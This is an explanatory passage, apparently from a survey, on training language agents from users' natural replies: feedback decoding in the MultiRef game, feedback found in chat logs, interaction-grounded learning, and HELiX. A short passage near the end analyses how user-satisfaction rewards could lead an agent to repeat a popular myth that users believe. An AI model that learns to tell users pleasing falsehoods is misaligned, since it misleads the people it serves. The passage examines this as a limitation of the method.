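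In the decoding prompt, Chen and colleagues instruct the model to classify the speaker's last message as positive, neutral or negative feedback. They explain that negative feedback often includes corrections and words like "no", "not" and "undo", and that positive feedback often includes "good" or "yes", or moves on to the next stage. A second version has only two labels, positive and negative, with an instruction to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. The instructions don't mention tangrams. The two most recent exchanges gave the decoder enough context, and more history seemed to distract it. Chen and colleagues also tried asking for a numerical score, but the model's scores were poorly calibrated.

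No message follows the last action of a game, so the decoder can't label it. When the pair wins, this is the action that completes the set, which means the agent never trains on its winning moves.

### Six systems and six rounds

A positive label earns a reward of 1, a neutral label 0 and a negative label −0.1. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to learn from these labels:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains on the actions with positive labels and discards all the others.
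- REINFORCE also uses the negative labels, with inverse propensity weights on the penalties.
- KTO treats positive labels as good answers and negative labels as bad ones, and ignores neutral labels.

Negative labels outnumbered positive ones by two or three to one, especially in the early rounds. For REINFORCE and KTO, the researchers therefore kept only about four negative examples for every five positive ones.

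Combining each learner with each version of the decoder gave six systems. In every round, each system played about 330 games with paid players. All six ran at the same time, with random assignment, so none got easier games or more practised players. The table shows the share of games they won, starting from 31.4%.

| Learner | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | Two | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
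| Filtered fine-tuning | Three | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| REINFORCE | Two | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| REINFORCE | Three | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| KTO | Two | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| KTO | Three | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |

The best system, filtered fine-tuning with two labels, continued for three more rounds and ended at 82%. Its games shortened from an average of 8.9 turns to 6.7. The study took four weeks and cost \$11,180 for 7,230 games containing 55,004 messages.

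Players' practice explains almost none of the gain. When Chen and colleagues brought back the original agent in the final round, it won 33% of its games, compared with 31% at the start. MultiRef players did change how they wrote, using a smaller vocabulary in the early rounds, but this didn't help the original agent. In CerealBar, by contrast, user adaptation accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

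Progress stalled at about 77% in rounds four and five. Chen and colleagues suspected that settings chosen for a small dataset no longer suited a larger one. They reran both rounds with more trainable parameters, which helped a little but didn't remove the slowdown. With only 330 games per round, chance could explain some of the final rise of about five points.

Pairs of people did much better, winning all 50 of their games in an average of 4.6 turns. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent lags because it learns only from the immediate reaction to each action. This makes it hard to learn how a late move should depend on a long conversation, and there are fewer late moves to learn from. The agent also lags behind people on single moves. By the last round, its action exactly matched an independent annotator's choice 52% of the time, up from 31%, while human listeners matched 79% of the time.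 Even people don't always match, probably because the descriptions are ambiguous.

### How often the decoder was right

To check the decoder, annotators read about 1,000 turns from each round. They first chose the action they thought the instruction called for, then read the speaker's next message and judged whether the speaker was satisfied. On a sample of games that three people annotated, they agreed about satisfaction 93% of the time but chose exactly the same action only 65% of the time. This is good evidence for the first half of Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, that people find it easier to read the feedback than to do the task, at least in this game.

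The decoder's precision, the share of its positive labels that were correct, was above 90% in every round. However, a positive label counted as correct if the annotators judged the reply either positive or neutral. If the decoder labels 100 actions positive, and annotators judge 70 of the replies positive, 22 neutral and 8 negative, its precision is 92%, although only 70 labels match the annotators' exactly. The figure therefore means that fewer than one in ten positive labels went to an action that had displeased the speaker. This is reasonable to measure, since rewarding a mistake does more harm than rewarding something neutral, but it makes the decoder look more accurate than a strict count would. The decoder's labels matched the annotators' exactly in a little over 60% of cases.

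The decoder also missed a lot of approval. About 15% of all its labels were negative even though the action had satisfied the speaker, often because the speaker showed their satisfaction only by moving on to the next target. Annotators judged that between 33% and 50% of the agent's actions had satisfied the speaker, depending on the round, so the decoder missed roughly 30% to 45% of the good actions. Filtered fine-tuning loses these examples, whereas REINFORCE and KTO penalise the agent for them.

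### Why complaints helped in CerealBar but not in MultiRef

Suhr and Artzi found that their CerealBar agent learned more slowly without negative feedback, but in MultiRef the systems that ignored it did best. The fairest comparison is between filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE, which differ mainly in whether they use the negative labels. With the two-label decoder, filtered fine-tuning led by eight points in the third round, which is unlikely to be chance. With three labels it led by 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. KTO did worse still, but this is weaker evidence about negative feedback because the researchers kept training the same KTO model instead of starting afresh each round. The two-label KTO model began to produce meaningless actions such as "Deselect select".

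Chen and colleagues attribute this to MultiRef's large action space. An agent that learns one action is wrong still knows little about which of the others is right, so negative feedback mostly pushes it towards choosing at random.

The arithmetic partly supports this. A CerealBar agent has five possible actions. If all five seemed equally likely to be right, ruling one out would raise the chance of each of the others from 20% to 25%. In MultiRef, the agent can select any combination of the ten shapes, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Ruling out one combination raises the chance of each of the others from only 0.0977% to 0.0978%. In both games, a "yes" identifies a correct action.

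But the agent doesn't choose evenly among 1,024 combinations. Most instructions describe one or two shapes. If the speaker asks for one more shape, the agent has at most ten candidates, and ruling out one of ten raises the chance of each of the others from 10% to 11%. If the agent has narrowed "the dog" down to two shapes, a "no" leaves only the other one. Negative feedback should therefore become more useful as the agent improves. This fits the CerealBar results, where the agent without negative feedback did about as well as the agent with it for the first few rounds. In MultiRef, the comparison stopped after three rounds, but the gap between filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE showed no sign of closing by then. With two labels, it was 5.1 points, then 2.5, then 8.0.

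The decoder's mistakes are another possible cause. If two-thirds to three-quarters of all labels are negative, and 15% of all labels are negative by mistake, then roughly a fifth of the negative labels are wrong. That is more than double the error rate for positive labels, and about three times the 7% that Suhr and Artzi found among their button-based rewards. But these mistakes are probably not the whole explanation, because REINFORCE won about 70% of its games with either decoder. If they were, the three-label decoder should have helped, since that decoder can label a doubtful reply neutral instead of negative.

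Many MultiRef actions also have two parts. After the complaint about the bird, the agent deselected it, as the speaker wanted, but wrongly selected another bird. The next complaint penalised both equally. A CerealBar agent gets a separate reward for each step, so a penalty can be more precise.

The size of the action space is therefore probably part of the explanation, but the games differ in too many other ways to say how large a part. Giving MultiRef players feedback buttons would show how much of the problem comes from misreading their words.

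### Feedback in ordinary chat logs

A MultiRef player who doesn't react to mistakes will probably lose. People using a chatbot have less reason to comment, but many do so anyway. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users give without being asked. They took the first 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 different models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback, or about a third. They sorted the 101 cases into five categories:

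| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Users rarely express approval. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting a chatbot helps users get what they want, while thanking it doesn't. The scarcity of approval is a problem for filtered fine-tuning, the most successful method in MultiRef, because it would discard more than 90% of these cases.

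Automatic extraction was much less accurate than in MultiRef. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, the five categories and asked it to find the feedback in the same conversations. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision). It found 58% of the real cases (recall). It chose the right category for only 38 of those 58, but it never confused approval with a complaint.

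The model needed the list of categories to recognize feedback, even though people may express feedback in only a few ways. When the researchers instead asked it to mark anything that showed how satisfied the user was, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched the human annotations. It often marked the user's original request, which came before there was an answer to give feedback on. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of the passages.

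The same study offers weak evidence on the dispute over negative feedback. After fine-tuning a model on positive examples, the researchers used KTO to add the clearest complaints, those that pointed out an error. The model's win rate against its untrained version rose by one to four points, depending on which automatic judge compared the answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation would predict no benefit, because a chatbot can write far more answers than there are moves in MultiRef. However, the model given the complaints had also trained for longer, which may account for the gain.

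*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched a larger collection of 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat data set. It used GPT-4 as the decoder, with a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as praise, thanks and following the chatbot's advice, and nine of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found feedback in about 12.8% of the conversations, with complaints in 13,582 and approval in 5,447. In a sample that people annotated, half of the complaints were requests to revise the answer, 19% pointed out factual errors, and 7% were about style.

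In that sample of 50 conversations, GPT-4 found 74% of the messages that expressed satisfaction, with a precision of 73%. It found only 48% of those that expressed dissatisfaction, though with a higher precision of 83%. The annotators also agreed less about dissatisfaction (kappa 0.54) than about satisfaction (kappa 0.70), which suggests that complaints in ordinary chats are harder to recognise than the blunt "no" of a MultiRef player.

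Shi and colleagues then used the complaints to build 20,281 preference pairs. In the main version, the answer that drew the complaint is the rejected one, and GPT-4 writes the preferred answer from a summary of what the user wanted. DPO needs both answers, but the preferred one is only a model's guess at what would have satisfied the user.

The two studies differ widely on how common feedback is. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their extractor on WildChat, it found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations, almost four times the rate that Shi and colleagues report for the same data set. Part of the difference arises because the extractor counts requests for clarification as feedback. Errors probably explain much of the rest, because more than half of the passages the extractor marked in the earlier test were marked wrongly, while GPT-4 missed more than half of the complaints.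 The annotated figure of about a third, from a different set of conversations, is more reliable than either, but it comes from a small sample.

These accuracy figures all measure whether a decoder agrees with other readers, who may also misjudge the user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The researchers tested how well models could identify these messages, using precision averaged over every possible cut-off between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". Random guessing would score 17.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method reached 33%.

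A stronger model might do somewhat better, but some of these users probably gave no sign of their dissatisfaction, so no model could detect it from the text. Satisfaction also varies from person to person. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) therefore collects ratings from the original users to determine whether a particular answer satisfied a particular person.

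### Hard replies

"Try again" is easy to interpret as feedback but harder to use as an instruction, because it doesn't describe what to select. MultiRef players used "try again" and two similar phrases 42 times in games with the original agent, but only three times in the third round of the best system. Each time, the agent had to find the description in an earlier message. Outside the game, the phrase is less clearly negative. Someone collecting ideas for a company name may write "try again" just to see more.

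Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of the words that decoders rely on. A player who writes "Oh great, another bird" is complaining, but "great" usually signals approval. Shi and colleagues' list also counts friendly jokes as a sign of satisfaction, so a decoder could mistake the remark for one of those too. The surrounding conversation may help, for example by showing that the player had asked for a rabbit. The published accuracy figures average over all replies, so they don't show how well decoders handle sarcastic ones.

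Negative words can mislead even when the user isn't being sarcastic. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats "no", "not" and "don't" as frequent signs that a programmer disliked the previous answer. Its manual reviews agreed with a model's satisfaction ratings in over 87% of cases. But "don't use any external libraries" may just be a requirement the programmer forgot to mention earlier.

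When a user thanks the agent for a wrong answer, the decoder can correctly detect satisfaction and still produce the wrong reward. This rarely happens in MultiRef because the game marks wrong selections in red on the speaker's screen. The main exception is when the agent picks a different target from the one the speaker described, and the speaker accepts it and moves on. A chat user who is given the wrong date for a historical event sees no such warning and may well say thanks. Two of Shi and colleagues' other signs of satisfaction, learning something new and following the chatbot's advice, can also occur when the user believes a wrong answer. A more accurate decoder wouldn't solve this, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

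Methods can give very different rewards to a change of subject. Chen and colleagues' prompt treats moving on as approval. This works well in MultiRef, where a speaker has little reason to move on while a wrong selection remains, but a chat user may move on because they have given up. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could make the opposite mistake. In one conversation, the chatbot explained how to write a search function, and the user then pasted in a line of code for displaying the results. GPT-5.1 took the apparent change of topic as a complaint, although the user hadn't marked the explanation as dissatisfying. Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's answer along with the user's message lowered its score from about 26% to 20%, barely better than guessing.

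*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a form of self-distillation that doesn't label replies. When a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message produces a training signal close to zero. That seems the safest treatment, since the second request isn't evidence of how good the email was.

The hardest case may be a new request that builds on a good answer. One user in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample asked a chatbot how it worked, received a general explanation, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extractor labelled this a request for clarification, which counts as mildly negative. The human annotator saw it as a new question. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it might count as approval, because the user had moved on to the next stage.

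Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) use a filter that keeps only complaints that should apply to everyone. It can remove many personal preferences and late additions, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions. But the filter doesn't establish whether the user was unhappy with the original answer.

Sometimes the reply alone isn't enough to determine that. A user in Saito and colleagues' study asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, then responded to the result with "SHORTER". The user had marked the bio as dissatisfying, but another might type the same word while polishing a draft they liked. The user's earlier messages can help. One of the researchers' methods looks for unusual messages, and its score rose from 20% to 33% when it was also given the user's previous message. The dissatisfied messages for which this context helped averaged about 10 words, while those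 that stood out with or without it averaged 28.

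## Learning when the reward is never observed

A contextual bandit learner improves by comparing rewards, but a user gives it only a reply. Chen and colleagues could turn replies into rewards because their decoder was a language model that had already learned that "great" usually means praise. An agent that hasn't learned this observes only the user's request, its own action and the user's reply. It never observes the latent reward, which is the user's actual satisfaction.

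Sometimes the reply can't make up for the missing reward, however much data the agent collects. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reply that only repeats the request and the action, both of which the agent already knows. If an agent learns the right policy from such replies in one world, there is another world with the same replies but a different right policy, where the agent fails. Any method that learns from words therefore has to assume something about how words relate to satisfaction.

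### Interaction-Grounded Learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, were thinking of devices such as a smart speaker that has to learn how its owner expresses pleasure and annoyance. Each turn has three steps:

1. The agent sees a context x and picks one of K actions, a.
2. The user has a latent reward r, which is either 0 or 1.
3. The agent sees a feedback vector y, a list of numbers that could encode a sound, an image or a sentence. It never sees r.

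The agent learns a policy π together with a decoder ψ, where ψ(y) is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the reward behind a reply. It can't just look for the pair with the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that treats every reply as praise would always win. Instead, it compares the policy with one that is known to be bad, such as choosing at random:

score(π, ψ) = average ψ(y) under π − average ψ(y) under random choice

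The method's main assumption is conditional independence: once the latent reward is fixed, the reply doesn't depend on the context or the action. Suppose a user says "zib" when pleased and "zob" when annoyed, whatever they asked for and whatever the agent did. The score then splits into two factors:

score(π, ψ) = [V(π) − V(random)] · [average ψ(y) when r = 1 − average ψ(y) when r = 0]

V(π) is the policy's true average reward. The second factor is the same for every policy, so if the decoder rates "zib" above "zob", the policy with the highest score also pleases the user most.

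However, the score is also positive when both factors are negative. An agent could mistake "zob" for praise and learn to book the wrong day every time. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that random choices are usually wrong. With three possible days, a random booking is right a third of the time. The correct policy and decoder score (1 − 1/3) · 1 = 2/3, while the reversed pair scores (0 − 1/3) · (−1) = 1/3, so the agent picks the correct pair. With only two days, both pairs score 1/2, and the agent can't tell praise from complaint.

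In their experiment, the agent had to name handwritten digits. It saw a picture of a 1 after a right answer and a picture of a 0 after a wrong one, but nobody told it which picture meant success. After 60,000 examples it named 82.2% of new digits correctly. A bandit learner that saw the true rewards reached 85.6%, and a supervised learner that saw the right answers reached 90.6%.

Sorting the replies into groups would have been enough for this task, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose a right answer produces a picture of a 7, and a wrong one produces any other digit at random. An agent that guesses at random is right a tenth of the time, so it sees all ten digits equally often. The replies would look the same if 3 were the sign of success. The agent can find the right sign only by checking which replies become more common when it changes its policy.

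When rewards are hidden, the agent acts randomly for longer at the start, until it has enough data to rule out the reversed solution. After that, regret grows as T^(2/3), the same worst-case rate that Langford and Zhang proved for visible rewards.

### Why spoken corrections break the assumption

Xie and colleagues considered conditional independence reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has a few favourite expressions, but the assumption fails for most corrections. "Not Monday" can only follow a Monday booking, so a Monday booking and a Wednesday booking get different replies even if they are equally wrong.

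This does no harm if the decoder can learn to group "not Monday" with "not Wednesday". It does harm when the same words mean different things after different actions. "Tuesday" confirms a Tuesday booking but corrects a Monday one. The 2022 paper illustrates the problem with an agent that must match a number from 1 to 10. After a wrong guess the reply is the guess itself, and after a right guess it is the next number up, with 1 following 10. A perfect policy then draws all ten replies equally often. So does random guessing, which means that the perfect policy scores zero with any decoder. An agent that always guesses 1 hears "1" 90% of the time, compared with 10% under random guessing. If its decoder takes "1" for praise, it scores 0.8, and the 2021 method prefers it to the perfect policy. (The paper puts the score at 0.9 because its calculation treats every guess of 1 as right, but the conclusion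 is the same.)

The 2022 method therefore learns a separate decoder for each action. Using only the Monday bookings, it trains two predictors of satisfaction, one from the request and one from the reply, to agree on real request-reply pairs but not on shuffled ones. This splits the replies into two groups but doesn't show which group is praise. Identifying the praise requires knowing in advance whether random Monday bookings are usually right or wrong. If they are usually wrong, the larger group must be the complaints.

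Xie and colleagues tested both methods on 271 classification data sets, with replies that contained the action as well as the reward. The 2021 method averaged 15.7% accuracy, worse than the 25.3% from always giving the same answer. The 2022 method averaged 35.7%, compared with 58.0% for a learner that saw the rewards. On the 83 data sets with at least 70,000 examples, the gap was much smaller, at 50.1% against 58.4%, so the 2022 method works but needs a lot of data.

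It still assumes that users who are equally satisfied with the same action reply in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets replies differ between users, but assumes that a user who is equally satisfied with two actions replies to both in the same way. The method tries to guess the action from the user and the reply. Suppose the agent books one of three days at random for someone who says "ta" to the right day and "hm" to the others. "Ta" identifies the day booked, while "hm" leaves two possibilities. Since good actions are rarer than bad ones, the reply that better identifies the action is the praise.

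Data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users exposed a flaw in this reasoning. The method raised dislikes by about 34% compared with the existing system. Most people ignore most images, so a dislike is as rare and as specific as a like, and the method had treated both as positive. Maghakian and colleagues fixed this by adding a third state, indifference, and marking some signals as definitely negative. The new version did about as well as the service's hand-designed reward, but it required someone to label part of the feedback.

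*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) later proved a T^(2/3) regret bound for the two-state version and applied it to written replies, although a language model simulated the users.

| Method | What a reply may depend on besides the latent reward | A reply that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nothing | "Not Monday" |
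| 2022 | The action | "Not Monday, my sister arrives on Tuesday" |
| Personalised | The user and the request | "Not Monday" |

The personalised method would wrongly classify "Not Monday" as praise, because the reply identifies the booking with certainty. Maghakian and colleagues note that the problem becomes intractable if replies can depend on both the user and the action without restriction.

These methods may do worst with the most helpful corrections. Suppose a user responds to every booking by naming the day they wanted. If that day is always Tuesday, they say "Tuesday" whatever the agent did, so no policy changes how often the agent hears it. Every policy therefore scores zero under the 2021 method, and the personalised method never detects a reward. A person would need to hear "Tuesday" only once because they know what the word means.

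### Learning from Language Feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, assume that the agent can read. Their model, called Learning from Language Feedback, has four parts:

- **Hypotheses.** A hypothesis, written η, is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine how good every action is and what feedback it would draw. "The user wants to travel on Tuesday" is a simple example. One hypothesis in the agent's set, η*, is true.
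- **The reward mapping.** For any hypothesis, the agent can work out r_η(a), the reward that action a would earn if the hypothesis were true. If the user wants Tuesday, a Tuesday booking earns 1 and a Monday booking 0.
- **The hypothesis verifier.** This is a function ℓ(a, o, η) that returns 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with reply o to action a, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't.
- **Unbiased feedback.** Replies may be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis must fit them at least as well as any other.

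Suppose the agent books Monday and the user writes, "No, later in the week." A feedback decoder labels the booking negative. The verifier instead checks the reply against each hypothesis, without judging the booking. It rules out "the user wants Monday" but not "the user wants Tuesday" or "the user wants Wednesday". The verifier only has to detect whether a reply contradicts a hypothesis, so it doesn't need a model of how users choose their words.

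In symbols, feedback is unbiased if, for every action a and every hypothesis η that might be true,

average ℓ(a, O, η) ≤ average ℓ(a, O, η′) for every other hypothesis η′

where O is a random reply from a world in which η is true. If a user who wants Tuesday types "Wednesday" by mistake 10% of the time, the Tuesday hypothesis has an average penalty of 0.1 and the Wednesday hypothesis 0.9. The feedback is noisy but unbiased.

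### The transfer eluder dimension

Replies differ in how much they reveal about reward. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension, which adapts a measure that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from visible rewards. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the agent has read the replies to all the earlier ones. A small dimension means a few replies resolve most of the uncertainty about reward.

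The exact definition compares pairs of hypotheses. Suppose η′ is true and has produced the replies to actions a₁, …, aₙ. Action a is ε-transfer dependent on those actions if, for every pair η and η′,

Σ [average ℓ(aᵢ, O, η) − lowest average ℓ(aᵢ, O, ·)] ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

The left side is small when η explains the replies almost as well as the best hypothesis. The right side requires η and η′ to agree, to within ε, about the reward for a. If some pair satisfies the left condition but not the right, a is independent of the earlier actions, and the agent could still mispredict its reward. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance of at least ε, every action is independent of those before it.

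Xu and colleagues analyze this for a solution with L reasoning steps and |S| options at each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. With 10 options and 5 steps, this is like guessing a five-digit code. Suppose the code is 41592 and the agent guesses 41000.

| Type of feedback | Reply | Order of the dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "Wrong" | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
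| Place of the first error | "The third digit is wrong" | \|S\| · L | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | "The third digit should be 5" | L | 5 |
| Full demonstration | "It's 41592" | 1 | 1 |

An agent guessing a numeric code may have to try every combination if it is told only "wrong". If it is also told where the first error is, it can fix one digit at a time, with at most ten options for each. If it is told the correct digit too, it needs only one attempt per error, and a full demonstration gives it the whole code at once. These are rough worst-case estimates.

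A reply can be this informative without stating the answer. If every position in a code is either 0 or 1, marking each position of a single guess right or wrong reveals the whole code. In MultiRef, marking the choice made for each of the ten shapes right or wrong would identify the targets immediately, but Chen and colleagues' decoder reduced every complaint to just "no".

Xu and colleagues also prove that, as measured by these dimensions, learning from language is never harder than learning from reward if the verifier can use the replies to tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. Vague replies don't meet this condition, and random text makes the dimension infinite. But a problem with a large dimension can still be easy. If the user names the best action and reveals nothing about the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the agent knows what to do.

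### HELiX

HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration, is Xu and colleagues' algorithm for this problem. On each turn, it does the following:

1. It discards every hypothesis whose average penalty so far is clearly higher than the lowest one.
2. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it finds the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

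Suppose the agent has narrowed the day down to Tuesday or Wednesday. The best booking depends on which day is right, so the agent books one of them. If the user is happy, the task is done. Otherwise, the reply rules out that day. The second step stops the agent from exploring once it knows the best action, even if it is still unsure how bad the other actions are.

Ignoring slowly growing terms, the regret over T turns is at most of the order

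T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Because of the square root, going from "wrong" to "the third digit is wrong" divides the bound by about 45, although it divides the dimension by 2,000. Halving the bound on average regret per turn takes 16 times as many turns, compared with eight times for a T^(2/3) bound. Xu and colleagues attribute the slow rate to how little they assume about the verifier. With a squared-error verifier, the bound improves to √T, for which four times as many turns are enough.

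An agent can't check every possible text, so the practical version prompts a language model for three hypotheses and the best action under each. The model then scores each action under each hypothesis, giving nine scores. If one action scores highest under all three hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Battleship, where the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and on Minesweeper, where it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. The agent saw hits, misses and numbers, but not its score. In both games, HELiX running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more reward than the same model did when it reasoned its way to a single action. HELiX used 4.02 times as many tokens as this baseline in Battleship and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole result, because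 a version without the second step used even more tokens and did worse than the full algorithm.

However, the practical version is looser than the theory. It prompts the model to judge whether an action fits a hypothesis, not how much reward the action would earn. Each action usually scores close to 1 under the hypothesis that produced it, so ties are likely, and the agent breaks them in favour of whatever the model suggested first. In one published example, the agent had hit three squares in a row of a five-square ship, and the model still generated the hypothesis that the ship might run in the other direction, which the theoretical algorithm would already have discarded. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's suggestions about 96% of the time, but the check doesn't measure how many false ones remained.

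### Testing the assumptions on real users

Battleship always reports hits and misses truthfully. People are less reliable, and each part of the model depends on them in a different way.

The true hypothesis has to be in the agent's set and stay true. A user who first wants Tuesday and later prefers Wednesday breaks the second condition. HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has discarded, so if it has already ruled out Wednesday, it can't adapt to the new preference.

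The reward mapping is easy for train tickets but harder for a request such as "make this speech funnier", because the agent would have to know which jokes someone with a given sense of humour would enjoy. If its estimates are off by up to δ, the regret bound grows by about 2δ per turn. An error of 0.05 could therefore reduce total reward by 100 units over 1,000 turns, and more feedback wouldn't reduce this loss.

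Sarcasm, ambiguity and everything else that misleads feedback decoders can also mislead the verifier. Occasional misreadings do little harm if they cancel out. A systematic error of size Δ causes a performance loss on every turn that grows with √Δ, so making the error 100 times smaller reduces the loss only tenfold.

The model also assumes that replies to an action follow a fixed pattern. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, a 2026 paper that treats complaints as evidence of hidden requirements, likewise assumes that a reply depends only on the latest action. MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment contradicts this, because people praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

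Unbiasedness is the hardest assumption to defend when many users share a false belief. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The correct answer is no, but 70% of those who reply believe it is yes, so they object when the chatbot says no and thank it when it says yes. The hypothesis "the answer is no" has an average penalty of 0.7, and "the answer is yes" has 0.3. With only these two hypotheses and a 5% allowance for bad luck, Xu and colleagues' formula would lead HELiX to discard the correct answer after about 200 replies. More replies would only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

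Independent slips don't have this effect. If 20% of users press the wrong key, the true hypothesis still has the lower penalty, and more data makes the agent more reliable. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which uses people's comments to match them with a language model, gives a regret bound that rises by at most one unit for each unit of misleading language. Rare misleading comments therefore raise the bound only slightly, but a shared false belief misleads the agent turn after turn, so the bound can keep rising.

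Most comments can be wrong even when only a minority of users believe the myth. If 20% of users believe it and half of them comment, while a tenth of the others do, about 56% of the comments will be wrong.

Adding a third hypothesis, "the answer is no, but most users believe it is yes," would not let the agent learn the right answer from the replies. This hypothesis fits the complaints perfectly, but so does "the answer is yes, and most users know it." The agent is back in Xie and colleagues' impossible case, where two worlds produce the same replies but call for different actions. It needs information from another source, such as an encyclopedia.

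Another response is to define the reward as users' satisfaction on reading the answer. Under that definition the feedback is unbiased, and the agent is right to learn to repeat the myth. Interaction-Grounded Learning has the same difficulty, because its decoder can recover only the kind of reward that people's reactions express. Whether users' words are enough therefore depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. They are a better guide to preferences, such as which day a user wants to travel, than to facts the user has wrong.

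### Weight updates and longer tasks

Xu and colleagues' guarantees apply to an agent that keeps its weights fixed and learns by reading its past actions and the replies to them. HELiX can discard one hypothesis without changing the others, but a gradient update to a large model is not that precise because it changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. If the same model also serves as the verifier and the reward mapping, an update can change how it interprets the next reply, whereas the proof assumes the verifier and the reward mapping stay fixed.

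The proofs for Interaction-Grounded Learning cover a policy that changes with training, but they assume the agent picks from a short list of actions and can try them at random. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with written replies, the agent chose among five prepared answers. A chatbot that writes its own answers has too many possible answers to sample evenly, and users wouldn't accept random ones.

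Both theories also treat each action as a bandit problem. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the personalised method to tasks with several steps, but only where the reward comes at the end. It leaves feedback during the task to future work, so it doesn't cover a user who interrupts to say that the agent has made a mistake.

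## Learning from the content of a correction

Suppose a user asks an agent to invite colleagues to a team lunch on Friday. The agent writes, "Dear colleagues, you are cordially invited to lunch in the canteen," and the user replies, "Too formal, and you missed the date." A feedback decoder turns this reply into a reward of −1, and REINFORCE then lowers the probability of every word in the invitation. "Lunch" gets the same reward as "cordially", and the missing date gets none because the agent didn't write it.

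A penalty also doesn't show the agent what to do instead, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. As with the Monday booking, it mostly raises the probability of whichever alternative was already most likely, so an agent penalised for "Dear" may just switch to "Greetings".

### Rewriting the answer and imitating the rewrite

An early way to learn from the content of a correction was to have a model use it to rewrite the answer, then fine-tune the agent to produce the rewrite from the original request alone. For the lunch invitation, the target output would be "Hi all, join us for lunch in the canteen on Friday". Because the training example omits the correction, the agent is trained to get the invitation right on the first attempt.

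Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built ReSpect, tested this on short Python programs in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. Their 6.1-billion-parameter model failed all 30 attempts at about a third of the 974 tasks. For each failed task, annotators chose an incorrect program and wrote what was wrong and how to fix it. One program, for example, added up a whole list when the task was to add up every other element. The annotators also wrote a corrected program, and each example took them 27 minutes on average.

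Chen, Scheurer and colleagues used 44 of these examples to train a second copy of the model to apply corrections. This copy fixed 61% of another 128 failed tasks, producing 78 programs that passed the tests. Fine-tuning the original model on those programs raised its first-try success on 100 other tasks from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on the annotators' own fixes gave 33%, and fine-tuning on the data set's reference solutions gave 22%. The researchers suspect that the reference solutions were too unlike the model's usual code, whereas a corrected program keeps most of what the model wrote and repairs the kind of mistake it makes.

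Before training, the second copy fixed 2.0% of programs per attempt when given the right correction and 0.4% when given one written for a different program. The difference shows that the correction's content mattered, but both rates are very low, so the copy needed its training. Even after training, it did worse with corrections that addressed more bugs, which suggests that replies containing two complaints may also be harder to learn from.

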